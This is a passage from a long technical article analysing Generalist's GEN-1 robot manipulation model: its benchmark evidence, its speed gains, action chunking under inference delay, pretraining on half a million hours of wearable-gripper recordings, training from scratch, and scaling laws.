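The runs should be spread over several days, more than one site, and different batches of objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the relevant sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects, so 200 attempts on one robot vacuum would provide little evidence about other models of vacuum. The report would list defective products, recoveries and interventions separately, with confidence intervals calculated from the variation between runs.

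A blind comparison of GEN-1 with GEN-0 would be difficult, because GEN-1 works almost three times faster and an evaluator would recognise it within seconds. A second person could instead inspect the finished boxes in random order without seeing the robots. This would hide the difference in speed and also catch boxes that look closed on video but aren't.

GEN-1 folds boxes fast enough that the 2,300 trials needed to tell 99% from 98% would take under eight hours of folding on one robot, plus the time to supply the boxes. Many research robots can take minutes over each attempt and need a person to reset the scene, so the same number of trials would take them weeks.

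An outside group could test GEN-1 without access to its weights. In RoboArena, the policies run on remote servers and evaluators receive only a network address, which also keeps the policies anonymous. Nguyen and colleagues also support remote servers, and their two-armed robot is fairly similar to Generalist's usual setup. If each of their 100 demonstrations per task took half a minute, they would total about 50 minutes, close to the hour of data that Generalist says GEN-1 needs. The main technical obstacle is network delay, which could hurt a model that reacts quickly to slipping cardboard, so Generalist might have to install a locked computer beside the robot instead.

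## How does GEN-1 work three times faster?

The claim that GEN-1 is three times faster comes from two tasks. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds and packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, and Generalist says it does both 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. GEN-0 took about 34 seconds to fold an identical box. Generalist doesn't give GEN-0's time for the phone, but the ratio implies about 43 seconds.

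### What Generalist timed

Generalist times box folding from when the robot touches the cardboard to fold it until the fold is complete. This excludes fetching the flat box and putting the finished one aside. That makes it easier to compare robots that collect their boxes in different ways, but it may overstate the gain over the full cycle, which determines how many boxes a robot folds per hour. If fetching and putting aside took five seconds for both models, for example, the full cycle would fall from 39 seconds to about 17, which is 2.3 times faster.

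The comparison also includes two models from Physical Intelligence. π0, from 2024, took about 34 seconds on an identical box. The newer π∗0.6 took about as long, but on what Generalist calls a "comparable but distinct box". An extra flap or a stiffer crease could easily change the time by a few seconds, so the second comparison is only approximate. *TWIRL #2* considers box folding the only task on which GEN-1 has clearly beaten another company's model at the same job. For the phone, the only published comparison is with GEN-0.

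Generalist doesn't say whether 12.1 seconds is an average or one of the better attempts, or whether the timed folds came from the trials that produced the 99% success rate. Hurrying usually causes mistakes, so a robot could be fast in one test and reliable in another without being both at once. The run of more than 200 boxes makes this less of a worry, though Generalist doesn't say how long that run took.

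Generalist also hasn't published how long the demonstrations took. It says GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, but the 2.8-fold speedup is relative to older models. If the demonstrators took 14 seconds per box, GEN-1 would be only slightly faster than them, and much of the gain over GEN-0 could come from better demonstrations.

### Why speeding up a recording fails

Replaying a recording of a slow fold *k* times as fast multiplies the velocities of the robot's arms by *k* and the accelerations by *k*². At 2.8 times the speed, the accelerations are almost eight times as large, so the motors have to overcome much larger inertial forces and the gripper has to hold the cardboard against larger forces too. Sometimes the motors aren't strong enough. When Generalist showed robots sorting fasteners in 2025, it named motor torque as the limit on how quickly they could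 finish.

Generalist's *physical commonsense* objects to artificially accelerated recordings because an object "does not actually fall twice as fast" when the robot's arm moves faster. A washer that slips from a height of 20 centimetres lands after about 0.2 seconds. In a recording played at double speed, it appears to land after 0.1 seconds, when a real washer would have fallen only 5 centimetres. A policy trained on that recording would reach for the washer in the wrong place.

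Slow handling is also more forgiving because the objects nearly stop when the hand stops. At higher speeds, a flap keeps swinging, friction changes as the card slides, and the camera images blur. With an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a gripper moving at half a metre per second blurs across 5 millimetres of the scene. At 2.8 times that speed, it blurs across 14 millimetres, which is a lot when a flap has to fit into a narrow slot. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) therefore argues that a policy that matches its demonstrator at normal speed may not match it at other speeds.

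In *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) trace part of the problem to the low-level controller, the software that turns a policy's commands into motor forces. Their simulated controller can move the arm at most 5 centimetres along each axis in one step. If two successive commands are for 3 centimetres each, merging them to save time produces a 6-centimetre command, which the controller cuts to 5. The training data then contain a movement that the robot can't make, so the arm ends up somewhere the policy hasn't seen.

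On a task of picking up and placing a can, a policy trained on the original demonstrations succeeded 92% of the time. When Li and colleagues sped up the demonstrations uniformly and retrained the policy, success fell to 87% at 1.5 times the speed, 60% at twice the speed and 1% at three times. The share of impossible commands rose from 30% to 60% and then 72%. Running the original policy at double speed without retraining shortened successful attempts by only 13% and lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points.

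To fix this, they merge commands only where the total stays within the controller's limit. With at most two commands merged at a time, the policy succeeded 96% of the time, and its successful attempts took 92 steps, compared with 110 for the original. This small, safe gain was possible because human operators used only a third to two thirds of the movement the controller allowed.

Other methods get more speed by choosing which parts of a task to accelerate. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a policy's possible actions vary at each moment. When the actions are nearly all the same, the moment probably needs precision, so the method speeds up the other parts more. The resulting policies ran up to three times faster and succeeded just as often. Li and colleagues dispute the reasoning. In their simulations, the moments with varied actions were often fast carrying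 movements in which the operator had already used most of the controller's range. Speeding those up did more harm than speeding up the supposedly delicate moments.

In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed both the policy and the controller. Their robot speeds up while reaching and slows down when the gripper is about to open or close. Because the operator's commands often ran ahead of the arm during the demonstrations, they trained the policy on the positions the arm actually reached, and they used a more accurate controller to follow those positions. Two real robots reached speeds up to 3.2 times those of the demonstrations, so at least some tasks can be done three times faster without anything like GEN-1's pretraining. However, the time the policy takes to compute its actions limits how much any such method can speed up a robot.

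### From camera image to movement

GEN-1 probably produces 100 actions a second, like both the models that Generalist showed in 2025 and GEN-1.5.

GEN-1.5 receives camera images, joint positions, language and up to 30 seconds of earlier video, but Generalist hasn't said how much earlier video GEN-1 uses. The network turns these inputs into a target for each arm, for example where the gripper should be next and how far it should open. A simpler controller then calculates the motor forces needed to move the arm there. As Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues explain, this controller usually runs much faster than the network and corrects the arm several times on the way to each target.

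At 100 actions a second, the robot needs a new target every 10 milliseconds, and a large network takes longer than that to produce one. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines the inference delay as the time between capturing an observation and having the resulting actions ready for the controller. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, ten action steps pass before the robot can use a camera image. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time, which can make it miss a flap. At 2.8 times slower, it would travel less than 4 centimetres and the delay would hardly matter.

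A delay of a tenth of a second is realistic. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took 76 milliseconds to run, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds to send data over a local network. The paper also cites OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that took 321 milliseconds even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. At 100 actions a second, that would be a delay of 32 steps. Generalist also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of GEN-0, but its design differs from OpenVLA's, so OpenVLA's delay isn't a good estimate for it or for GEN-1.

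Engineers can shorten the delay with better software and faster chips. But as long as one pass through the network takes more than 10 milliseconds, the robot has to keep moving while it waits for the result.

### Moving while the network computes

The standard solution is action chunking, in which the network plans a series of actions at once. π0.5 plans one second of movement at a time, as 50 actions. Many robots carry out part of a plan, stop while the network calculates the next one, and then move again. With 25 actions per round and a delay of around 90 milliseconds, the robot stands still about 15% of the time. The stops also make the movement jerkier than anything in the demonstrations.

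A robot can avoid the stops by starting the next calculation early. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a schedule in which the robot carries out 25 actions from each plan and the calculation takes six steps, so it can begin after the nineteenth action. But the new plan may not fit the old one. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm approaching an obstacle. If the old plan goes over the obstacle and the new one goes under it, switching halfway would jerk the arm violently. Averaging the two plans might send the arm straight into the obstacle.

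Their solution, real-time chunking, keeps the actions from the old plan that the robot will carry out before the new plan is ready, and generates the rest to follow smoothly from them. Photo-repair software works similarly, filling in a missing area to match the part that survives. The method is fairly easy to use with π0.5, which refines random numbers into a movement in several passes, because each pass can pull the new plan towards the old one.

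How hard it pulls depends on how far ahead the action is. In one example, the network plans 16 actions and the calculation takes four steps. The first four actions have a weight of 1, so the new plan should copy them. The next seven have weights of *c*(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), where *c* falls in equal steps from 7/8 to 1/8. This gives 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh. The last five have a weight of zero because the old plan doesn't reach that far. The robot therefore keeps its immediate course but can change later actions.

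Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking in 480 attempts at six tasks with two-armed robots. The robot made the same movements about 20% faster than one that stopped between plans. When they added up to 200 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking completed work just as quickly, while the stopping robot slowed steadily. Averaging the plans at these delays made the arms shake so badly that their safety stops triggered. Real-time chunking was faster even with all the pauses subtracted, because the robot made fewer mistakes and spent less time on retries. Fewer mistakes may also explain some of GEN-1's gain over GEN-0, which failed on about one box in five and probably fumbled many of the others.

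Real-time chunking hides the delay but doesn't remove it. If a flap springs back just after the camera captures an image, the robot still has to finish its fixed actions before it can respond. *PACT-VLA* (2026) reduces this problem by using images that arrive during the calculation to choose between several candidate plans at the last moment. It improved several models in simulation and on real robots, and could be combined with other ways of handling delay.

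The delay also limits how much a robot can speed up, because a robot that moves too fast finishes its plan before the next one arrives. In SAIL, the time per action must exceed the delay divided by the number of new actions in each plan. With a 100-millisecond delay and eight new actions, each action must last more than 12.5 milliseconds, which would rule out 100 actions a second. Longer plans relax the limit, but their later actions depend on older images.

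Some designers split the network instead. A large part processes the scene a few times a second and selects the next step, such as folding the left flap, while a small part steers the grippers many times a second without waiting for the large one. Black and colleagues point out that this design limits the size of the fast part and requires its own training method. A small network may steer quickly but capture less about how cardboard behaves, which is a serious drawback if most of the skill in folding a box lies in the steering.

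### Harmonic Reasoning and paged attention

Generalist addresses the delay with Harmonic Reasoning, its method for letting the model think and act at the same time. *TWIRL #2* quotes a one-sentence description of the method, which mentions an interplay between "asynchronous, continuous-time streams of sensing and acting tokens".

A token is a unit of data, such as part of a word in a chatbot or, here, part of an image or a movement. A chatbot reads a prompt and then writes its answer, so its tokens arrive in a fixed order. A robot's camera may deliver an image every 33 milliseconds while the arms need a target every 10. "Asynchronous" presumably means that sensing and acting run on separate clocks, so neither has to wait for the other. "Continuous-time" suggests that the model uses the time each token occurred as well as its place in the sequence. If it does, it could learn during training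 to allow for an image being 80 milliseconds old and aim for where the flap will be by the time the arm moves.

That is only one reading of a very short description. Generalist hasn't published the delay, the hardware, or how soon a new image can change a movement. Its account of GEN-1.5 refers to "100 Hz action trajectories", which may mean the model plans several actions at once, as other models do. In *beyond world models*, Generalist says it designed its own way of running the model instead of relying on decisions others had made for different purposes, but it doesn't describe the design.

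Generalist also mentions "new forms of paged attention to enable real-time inference" in its GEN-1 announcement. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, uses attention to relate each token to the ones before it. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores some numbers for every earlier token. The final length of a text is often unknown in advance, so a simple program reserves enough memory for the longest text allowed. If it reserves room for 1,000 tokens and the text ends after 300, the space for the other 700 stays empty.

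Woosuk Kwon and colleagues introduced paged attention in 2023 to reduce this waste on chatbot servers. It divides the stored numbers into small blocks, puts the blocks wherever there is free memory, and keeps a table of where they are. With blocks of 16 tokens, at most 15 places per text go unused. Operating systems have long managed a computer's memory in a similar way.

Paged attention usually lets one server handle more conversations at once. A robot folding boxes has only one stream of images to process, so ordinary paged attention wouldn't make its next movement start much sooner. Generalist's version presumably does something else as well. It might help with a rolling memory, in which a new image replaces the oldest one many times a second, since the software could reuse one block without moving the rest. But Generalist hasn't explained what is new about its version or how many milliseconds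 it saves.

### Learning to be faster than the demonstrations

Generalist gives three reasons for GEN-1's speed: a new version of Harmonic Reasoning, pretraining on recordings of people working quickly with data hands, and learning from experience. The first two can't fully explain it, because GEN-0 already used Harmonic Reasoning and was also pretrained on data from people wearing Generalist's devices, yet it took as long as π0 to fold a box. Much of the gain therefore most likely comes from learning from experience, although Generalist also added data and computing power and hasn't published a test that separates their effects.

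A policy trained only by imitation learns to work at the demonstrator's pace. If the demonstrator paused for two seconds to look at a flap, the policy learns to pause for two seconds too. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the result, such as a box folded quickly. Suppose the robot folds ten boxes and one attempt is quicker because the gripper happened to catch two creases in one movement. Training makes that movement more likely, the next ten attempts vary around the improved version, and the process repeats. The policy can end up faster than anyone who demonstrated the task.

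This also avoids the problem with accelerated recordings. When the robot practises at high speed, its cameras record how a flap actually swings and how the card slides at that speed, so the training data match the conditions in which the policy will work.

A common way to reward speed is to discount success by the time it takes. If a finished box is worth 1 point at the start and that value is multiplied by 0.98 every second, a box that takes *T* seconds is worth 0.98ᵀ. A box finished in 34 seconds is worth 0.50, and one finished in 12.1 seconds is worth 0.78. The factor of 0.98 is only an illustration, because Generalist hasn't published its objective.

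Training with this simple reward could produce a fast but unreliable robot. A robot that finishes in 12.1 seconds but ruins a third of its boxes would average 0.52 points per attempt, slightly more than one that takes 34 seconds and never fails. If each ruined box subtracted 10 points, the fast robot would need a success rate of at least 97.4% to score higher. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues evaluate their robots with a similar kind of measure, which gives more credit for faster successes and the same penalty for every failure. Since GEN-1 is both faster and more reliable than GEN-0, Generalist must have discouraged failure somehow, either through the reward or in another part of training.

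A final score doesn't show which of the thousand or so movements in a fold saved time. Many methods therefore train a second network to estimate how well the attempt is going at each moment. Suppose the robot normally needs another 10 seconds from some point in the fold, which makes its position worth 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. It then spends one second on a different grasp that leaves only 7 seconds of work. The total is now 8 seconds, worth 0.85, so the grasp was better than expected and training should encourage it. Physical Intelligence used this type of estimate to train the model in *π∗0.6* (2025).

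Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues cite earlier systems that practiced on their own attempts but became only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast and succeeded less often. GEN-1 may have done much better because it began with a stronger model, or its demonstrations may already have been quick. Comparing its cycle times before and after practice would distinguish between these explanations, but Generalist has published only the final times.

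## What was GEN-1 trained on, and why from scratch?

Before GEN-1 practises a task on a robot, it is trained on more than half a million hours of recordings of people working with their hands. Generalist chose this kind of data when it started in 2024. It began training the network from scratch later, because the dataset had grown large enough to make that possible. Barry told Automated that training from scratch was never a goal in itself.

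### From a hand movement to a training example

Data hands, the wearable pincers used to make these recordings, strap onto the wrists, according to the Forbes report that FutureParty quotes. The Ars Technica article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that they capture even very small hand movements along with the video. Castellanos told Mitchell that Generalist's gripper has one degree of freedom, which means it can only open and close. All other movement comes from the wearer's arm.

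Generalist hasn't published the design, but *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this kind of device works. The paper describes a handheld, 3D-printed gripper with a trigger and a GoPro camera. The gripper, usually called UMI, weighs 780 grams, and its parts cost $371 including the camera. To run a trained policy, the team mounts the same camera and fingers on a robot arm in the same arrangement, so the robot's view looks almost exactly like the view in the recordings.

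A policy has to learn which movement to make, so its training data must include the gripper's movements as well as the video. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from landmarks in the video and from the GoPro's motion sensors, which help when the picture blurs. Printed markers on the fingers show how far they are open. Each moment of the recording yields an observation (the image, the gripper's recent path and its opening) and an action (where the gripper goes next and how far it opens).

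UMI expresses each action relative to the gripper's current pose, meaning its position and orientation. If Tₜ is a matrix describing the pose at time *t*, the movement to the pose *k* steps later is Tₜ⁻¹Tₜ₊ₖ. "Four centimetres forward, tilting ten degrees left" therefore describes the same movement in a home kitchen as on a robot in an office, even though the two places don't share a coordinate system.

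During training, the network predicts the next action from the observation. The training program compares this prediction with the correct action and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). If data hands record 100 actions a second, the rate Generalist's robots use, one hour of data provides 360,000 such comparisons.

The recording also holds some information about force. UMI's fingers are soft, so if they close to 38 millimetres around a 40-millimetre box, the 2-millimetre difference indicates how hard the person squeezed.

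A robot's cameras and motors add delays of up to hundreds of milliseconds that the recordings don't have, so Chi and colleagues measure the delays and send commands early. People can also reach places, or move at speeds, that a particular arm can't. UMI filters out those recordings afterwards, while *FeasibleCap* (2026) guides people to stay within the robot's limits as they record. UMI policies trained without any robot demonstrations succeeded in 70% of tests in places and with objects they hadn't been trained on.

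### How the method spread

Handheld grippers are older than UMI. Chi and colleagues cite several earlier ones, which were mostly used to teach robots simple grasps or slow picking and placing. Mitchell, a venture capitalist, calls UMI's findings the foundation of Generalist, but Barry says the founders knew about the method years before the paper. He says they had known since around 2018, when Florence made a video of it in the laboratory of Russ Tedrake, later a co-author of UMI. At the time they didn't know what to do with so much data. Large language models later gave them the idea of training one big network on all of it.

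The UMI team released its hardware designs and software, and many researchers have since built variants. *DexUMI* (2025) uses the human hand as the interface for robot hands with several fingers. *RUMI* (2026) matches the recording device to a gripper made by Robotiq and adds augmented reality and touch feedback. *RUMI* also cites versions with touch sensors, force sensors and 3D vision.

Companies have adopted the method too. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, released an open recording gripper called Grabette and hopes its users will build a large shared dataset. Trossen Robotics' *TRumi Handheld Manipulation Data Collection System* costs about $2,200 for a pair with cameras. Genesis AI, which raised $500 million in November 2026, pairs a recording glove with its own robotic hands, according to *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026). A competitor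 could therefore copy the basic device fairly easily, but matching half a million hours of recordings would be much harder.

### Robots, wearable grippers and video

The main alternatives are teleoperation and ordinary video. One Y Combinator start-up says a teleoperated robot often costs $40,000 or more, though it sells a rival device for under $300. AgileX's *What Is UMI?* cites a test from the UMI paper in which teleoperators recorded 35 demonstrations an hour of arranging a cup. They used a SpaceMouse, a small 3D joystick that is clumsier than the puppet-like arms many laboratories now use.

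| | Teleoperation | Wearable or handheld gripper | Ordinary video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A robot, often $40,000 or more | $371 for one UMI gripper | Existing footage or a camera |
| Pace of work | Often slow | Close to natural | Natural |
| What the person feels | Often little or nothing | Contact through the gripper | Contact with bare hands |
| Actions in the recording | The robot's own movements | The gripper's path and opening | None, so software has to infer them |
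| Gap between bodies | None | Similar gripper, different arm | Different hand, arm and usually viewpoint |

Video is by far the most plentiful training data, but it doesn't include actions. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dataset as pairs of observations and actions, (oₜ, aₜ), and a video as observations only. Software can estimate a hidden change *z* that explains how one frame led to the next, such as "the lid turned", but someone still has to convert *z* into commands for a particular robot. Video also doesn't record force, so a video of a hand closing a box doesn't show how hard the hand pressed.

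The RAI Institute describes how some companies record new video for this purpose, using head-mounted cameras or glasses that track people's hands and wrists. This gives software better evidence about the movements, but a human hand still has many more joints than a two-finger gripper.

Generalist could have afforded enough robots to record its data in one building. In late 2025 it reported recording 10,000 hours a week, which would take 250 robots running 40 hours each. At $40,000 per robot, they would cost $10 million, and Forbes reports that Generalist had raised $140 million. But 250 robots in a warehouse would mostly record what happens in that warehouse. Putting a robot in each of 2,000 homes and workplaces would cost $80 million, not counting delivery, while 2,000 pairs of UMI grippers would cost about $1.5 million and could be sent by post.

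### The argument over teleoperation

Generalist also thinks teleoperation makes people move badly. A person holding a washer tightens their grip without thinking when it starts to slip. A teleoperator feels little or nothing, may have a poor view, and controls a robot that responds late. Generalist argues in its post on physical common sense that this pushes operators from fast reflexes towards slow, deliberate planning. Their movements become stiff, and a policy that imitates them becomes slow and jerky.

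By contrast, data hands let wearers feel the force of an object on their fingers. Generalist says that after a few minutes people stop thinking about the device and start reacting, and that people have used it to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures. An engineer at Sunday Robotics, which also uses wearable devices, told Indie Hackers that teleoperators are "pinching air". Both companies have an interest in this argument, but Potter, a writer on construction and industry, also finds teleoperation clunky and understands that only a fraction of the data it produces is useful.

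The best argument for teleoperation is that it records only movements the robot can make, so the data reflect the arm's reach, motor limits and delays. AgileX, which sells a UMI-style device, still considers teleoperation ideal for work that needs precision finer than 2 millimetres. Karcini and colleagues conclude that the strongest robot policies still mostly depend on data that contain robot actions. Generalist itself says that earlier general-purpose models with success rates above 90% relied on enormous teleoperation datasets, so the method works for those who can pay for it.

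A person's sense of touch can make their actions harder for a network to imitate. Suppose someone feels a box start to slip and grips harder, but the slip is too small to show on camera. The recording then contains two nearly identical images, only one of which is followed by a firmer grip, and the network can't predict from the images which action comes next. A teleoperator who works by sight relies on information that the robot's cameras can also provide. Force sensors in the fingers would reduce this problem, but Generalist hasn't said whether data hands have them.

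Generalist also hasn't published a comparison of the same network pretrained on equal hours of data from each method, which would settle the dispute. Its success with data hands shows that reliable work on a few tasks doesn't require a large teleoperation dataset, but not how well GEN-1 would have done with one.

### Half a million hours

In November 2025, Generalist reported 270,000 hours of recordings and said it was adding more than 10,000 a week. At 10,000 a week, the total would have reached around 480,000 hours by the GEN-1 announcement about 21 weeks later. Reaching the announced half a million required about 11,000 a week, which is consistent with Generalist's description of its collection as accelerating. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because recordings made in the last days before the launch would have come too late for GEN-1's training.

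The dataset's growth since then is less clear. In July 2026, Generalist still gave its size as "more than half a million hours", although even at the old rate it would have added well over 100,000 hours by then. The company may have kept using a round number.

Half a million hours is about 57 years of continuous activity, or 250 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. DROID, a well-known academic dataset of teleoperated robots, has 350 hours, according to Karcini and colleagues, so Generalist's dataset is about 1,400 times larger. For GEN-0, Generalist built a training system that could process 6.85 years of recordings a day. At that speed, one pass through half a million hours would take just over eight days. The company also had to install dedicated internet lines and build its own upload machines because home connections couldn't carry the data.

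The recordings come from homes, bakeries, laundromats, warehouses and factories. Generalist says they show millions of activities, from peeling potatoes to threading bolts, and labels them with text so its staff can search them. By July it had tried about 9,000 variations of its gripper, including different fingers and attached tools, to expose the model to more kinds of contact. In August, Generalist described searching 1,891,392 scenes for precedents for something GEN-1.5 had done.

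According to the launch post, the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 were trained without robot data, meaning recordings made on a robot. However, Generalist's GEN-0 post calls its collection effort "robot data operations" and says it used thousands of "data collection devices and robots". The two posts are compatible if the robots supplied only the later, task-specific data, but Generalist doesn't explain this.

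The claim is also less dramatic than it would be if the model had learned from bare hands. The base model had no training in controlling motors or working within a robot arm's limits, but it was trained on half a million hours of pincers handling objects. When it first runs on a robot with a two-finger gripper, the movements near the object resemble its training data, but the arm is new. This is one reason GEN-1 still needs about an hour of robot data for each task.

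### Which recordings help most

Generalist doesn't treat all these hours as equally useful. For GEN-0, it compared models pretrained on eight different mixtures of recordings from three outside partners, which it calls A, B and C. Class 1 recordings show specific tasks, and in class 3 people do anything they like. Class 2 is in between. Generalist fine-tuned each model on ten sets of long tasks, in groups for dexterity, practical applications and generalisation. The results for dexterity, multiplied by 1,000, were:

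| Pretraining mixture | Prediction error | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A, class 1 | 3.08 | 2.01 |
| Partner A, class 2 | 3.06 | 1.89 |
| Partner A, class 3 | 3.06 | 1.98 |
| Partner A, classes 2 and 3 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| Partner B, class 1 | 3.03 | 1.89 |
| Partner B, class 2, objects | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| Partner B, class 2, skills | 3.02 | 1.83 |
| Partner C, class 3 | 3.06 | 1.92 |

Prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. Reverse KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is harder to interpret. There are often several good ways to pick up a box, so Generalist samples several predictions from the model for the same moment. When the distances are small, its formula for reverse KL is roughly half the average squared distance from the predictions to the recorded action, minus half the average squared distance between the predictions. If two models'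 predictions are equally close to the recorded action, the model with more varied predictions has the lower reverse KL.

This explains why the model trained on partner A's combined classes had the highest prediction error but almost the lowest reverse KL. Its predictions probably covered a wider range of movements. Generalist says models like this can be a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs variety to find improvements. Models with low scores on both measures, such as the one trained on partner B's "skills" recordings, tend to do better when fine-tuned on demonstrations. The best data mixture therefore depends on how the company plans to train the model next.

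From these and other comparisons, Generalist concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Combining the classes seems to support this, since it gave a prediction error about 3% higher than either class alone. But Generalist doesn't give the size of any mixture and may have kept the total hours equal, in which case the table doesn't show the effect of volume. The differences are also small, with the highest error for dexterity less than 5% above the lowest. Generalist reports no margin of error, and no success rates on real robots for the eight models.

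Partners A and B both made class 1 recordings, but B's led to lower errors in all three groups of tasks. Generalist uses results like this to tell its partners what to record and how.

### Who wears the data hands

To find people, Generalist mailed the devices to volunteers, brought people into its offices, and worked with partners that had access to large workforces. Some of the instructions were as simple as "Do your laundry." Barry says many people were too confused to take part until the company could show them videos of working robots. Partners now train their own workers in several countries. A reporter for Wired's *I Saw the Future of AI in a Robot That Can Learn* saw a crate of several hundred grippers at the Massachusetts office, meant for workers in Mexico and elsewhere.

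Some wearers are already doing a paid job and receive extra money for recording it. Others are paid to wear the device while doing whatever they want, often at home. Barry says Generalist is "very, very upfront" that the recordings train robots, which could eventually do the same work. Some people were excited, especially those in jobs they didn't much like, and others were less enthusiastic. Barry had expected more objections.

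In its posts on its models, Generalist doesn't give pay rates or explain what happens when a camera captures a child or a bank statement on the kitchen table. Wrist cameras point at the work, but a wide lens like UMI's 155-degree one also captures much of the room. Other companies face the same privacy issue. Trend Hunter's *Egocentric Data Capture Devices* describes Human Archive, a start-up that gives gig workers caps with cameras and offers their customers lower prices if they agree to the recording.

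### What "99% from scratch" means

Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, starting from random values. Builders of vision-language-action models (VLAs) instead copy most of the parameters from an existing image-and-text model.

Barry told Automated that Generalist keeps the remaining 1% because removing it made the model worse in a test the company ran before it had much data. Generalist hasn't repeated the test, though Barry suspects it could now go to 100%.

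Generalist hasn't said what the 1% does. In a network of 7 billion parameters, the size of one version of GEN-0, 1% would be 70 million, enough for a modest network that converts camera images into a form the rest of the model can use. If that is its role, every camera image GEN-1 receives passes through parameters trained on someone else's data, and they have more influence than their small share suggests. The 1% could equally be something less important, such as a table of word meanings.

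### Is pretraining on web data a crutch?

Generalist accepts that pretraining on images and text helps when robot data are scarce, but calls it a "crutch". Its founders helped invent vision-language-action models (VLAs), which rely on this pretraining. They think the data shortage that justified VLAs has ended, at least for Generalist. Web data also lack what a robot most needs, which is physical experience of handling objects, including when they slip.

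Barry adds that a network can store only so much, and that knowledge from Wikipedia takes up room that could hold knowledge of friction and contact. Generalist also wants the freedom to design every part of the model for real-time control, which is harder when most of the network comes from a chatbot.

The capacity argument is weaker than it sounds. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review of recent robot models, cites research in which models lost much of their image-and-text knowledge during robot training, so that knowledge evidently doesn't take up capacity permanently. A method called Knowledge Insulation protects it from being overwritten, and robots performed tasks and followed instructions better as a result. If the knowledge were useless, protecting it shouldn't have helped. Generalist could reply that those models had far less physical data than GEN-1, so they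 still needed the image-and-text knowledge.

The NVIDIA review agrees with Generalist that VLAs have a serious weakness: they may recognize a red mug, but they still have to learn from limited robot data how to pick one up. The review favors world-action models, which start from a network pretrained on video instead. That network has already learned how scenes change when hands and tools move, and is then trained to output robot actions. Some versions first predict a video of the finished movement, then infer which actions would produce it.

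Some evidence supports this approach. Two such models, DreamZero and Fast-WAM, performed best when they kept training on video prediction while learning robot actions. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 trained faster when it was given an image of the desired result, which suggests that information about what should happen next makes the right action easier to find.

NVIDIA's author also gave Google's video generator Veo 3.1 a picture of a robot beside a toaster and asked for a video of the robot pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. Veo had no robotics-specific training, yet it produced smooth, plausible movements in the right order. But the lever never went fully down, and the two-finger gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. Veo had learned roughly what handling a toaster looks like, but not the details of contact and hardware that data hands are designed to record.

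The review describes the main arguments for video pretraining as hypotheses, because nobody has yet tested them in clean, matched comparisons. Generalist's case for training from scratch hasn't been tested that way either. Its comparison with a baseline without pretraining shows that GEN-0 benefited greatly from pretraining on physical data, but that baseline isn't a VLA. A direct test would train two networks of the same size and design on the same half a million hours of data, one starting with random parameters and the other with parameters from an image-and-text or video model. The closest test Generalist has described is Barry's old experiment with the last 1%, in which the borrowed parameters helped.

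GEN-1's tasks also suit training from scratch. A robot needs little general knowledge to pack the same phone all day, but to "put away anything that will spoil" it needs to know which foods belong in a fridge. Generalist's recordings have text labels, so its models can learn some language from them, but probably much less about the world than a model trained on the web. That may be why Google DeepMind, which wants robots to follow open-ended instructions, still builds VLAs. The NVIDIA review predicts that the most successful approach will eventually combine VLAs with video models. A company with enough physical recordings could add them to that mixture instead of choosing one approach.

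## How much of the improvement comes from scale?

Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist nearly doubled its pretraining data, from 270,000 hours to more than half a million, and used more computing power. It credits GEN-1's results to this "further scaling", helped by better algorithms. Most of its evidence comes from experiments on GEN-0, in which more pretraining data clearly helped. But nearly doubling the data is unlikely, by itself, to have raised the average success rate from 64% to 99%.

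### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power used in training. Language-model developers use these laws to estimate from small, cheap runs how well a larger model will do. Generalist fitted this one to GEN-0:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in action trajectories (recorded sequences of movement). L(D) is the model's error in predicting the next action on a given set of tasks after post-training, with the amount of task data and fine-tuning held fixed. D_c and α are constants estimated from the experiments. D_c is the amount of pretraining data at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α determines how quickly the error falls as D grows.

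Suppose α is 0.1 and the number of trajectories grows in proportion to hours. Going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would then cut the error by about 6%, since (270,000/500,000)^0.1 is about 0.94. Halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. Starting from 270,000 hours, that means about 276 million hours, or more than 500 years of recording at 10,000 hours a week. If α were 0.3, the same growth to 500,000 hours would cut the error by 17%, and ten times the data would halve it.

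The formula also implies that error keeps falling toward zero as data grows. But people fold the same box in slightly different ways, so no amount of data lets a network predict every movement exactly, and the real error must level off above zero. Generalist uses its law to predict how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion trajectories. That prediction is reliable only if the error is still far from levelling off at that scale.

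### What Generalist tested with GEN-0

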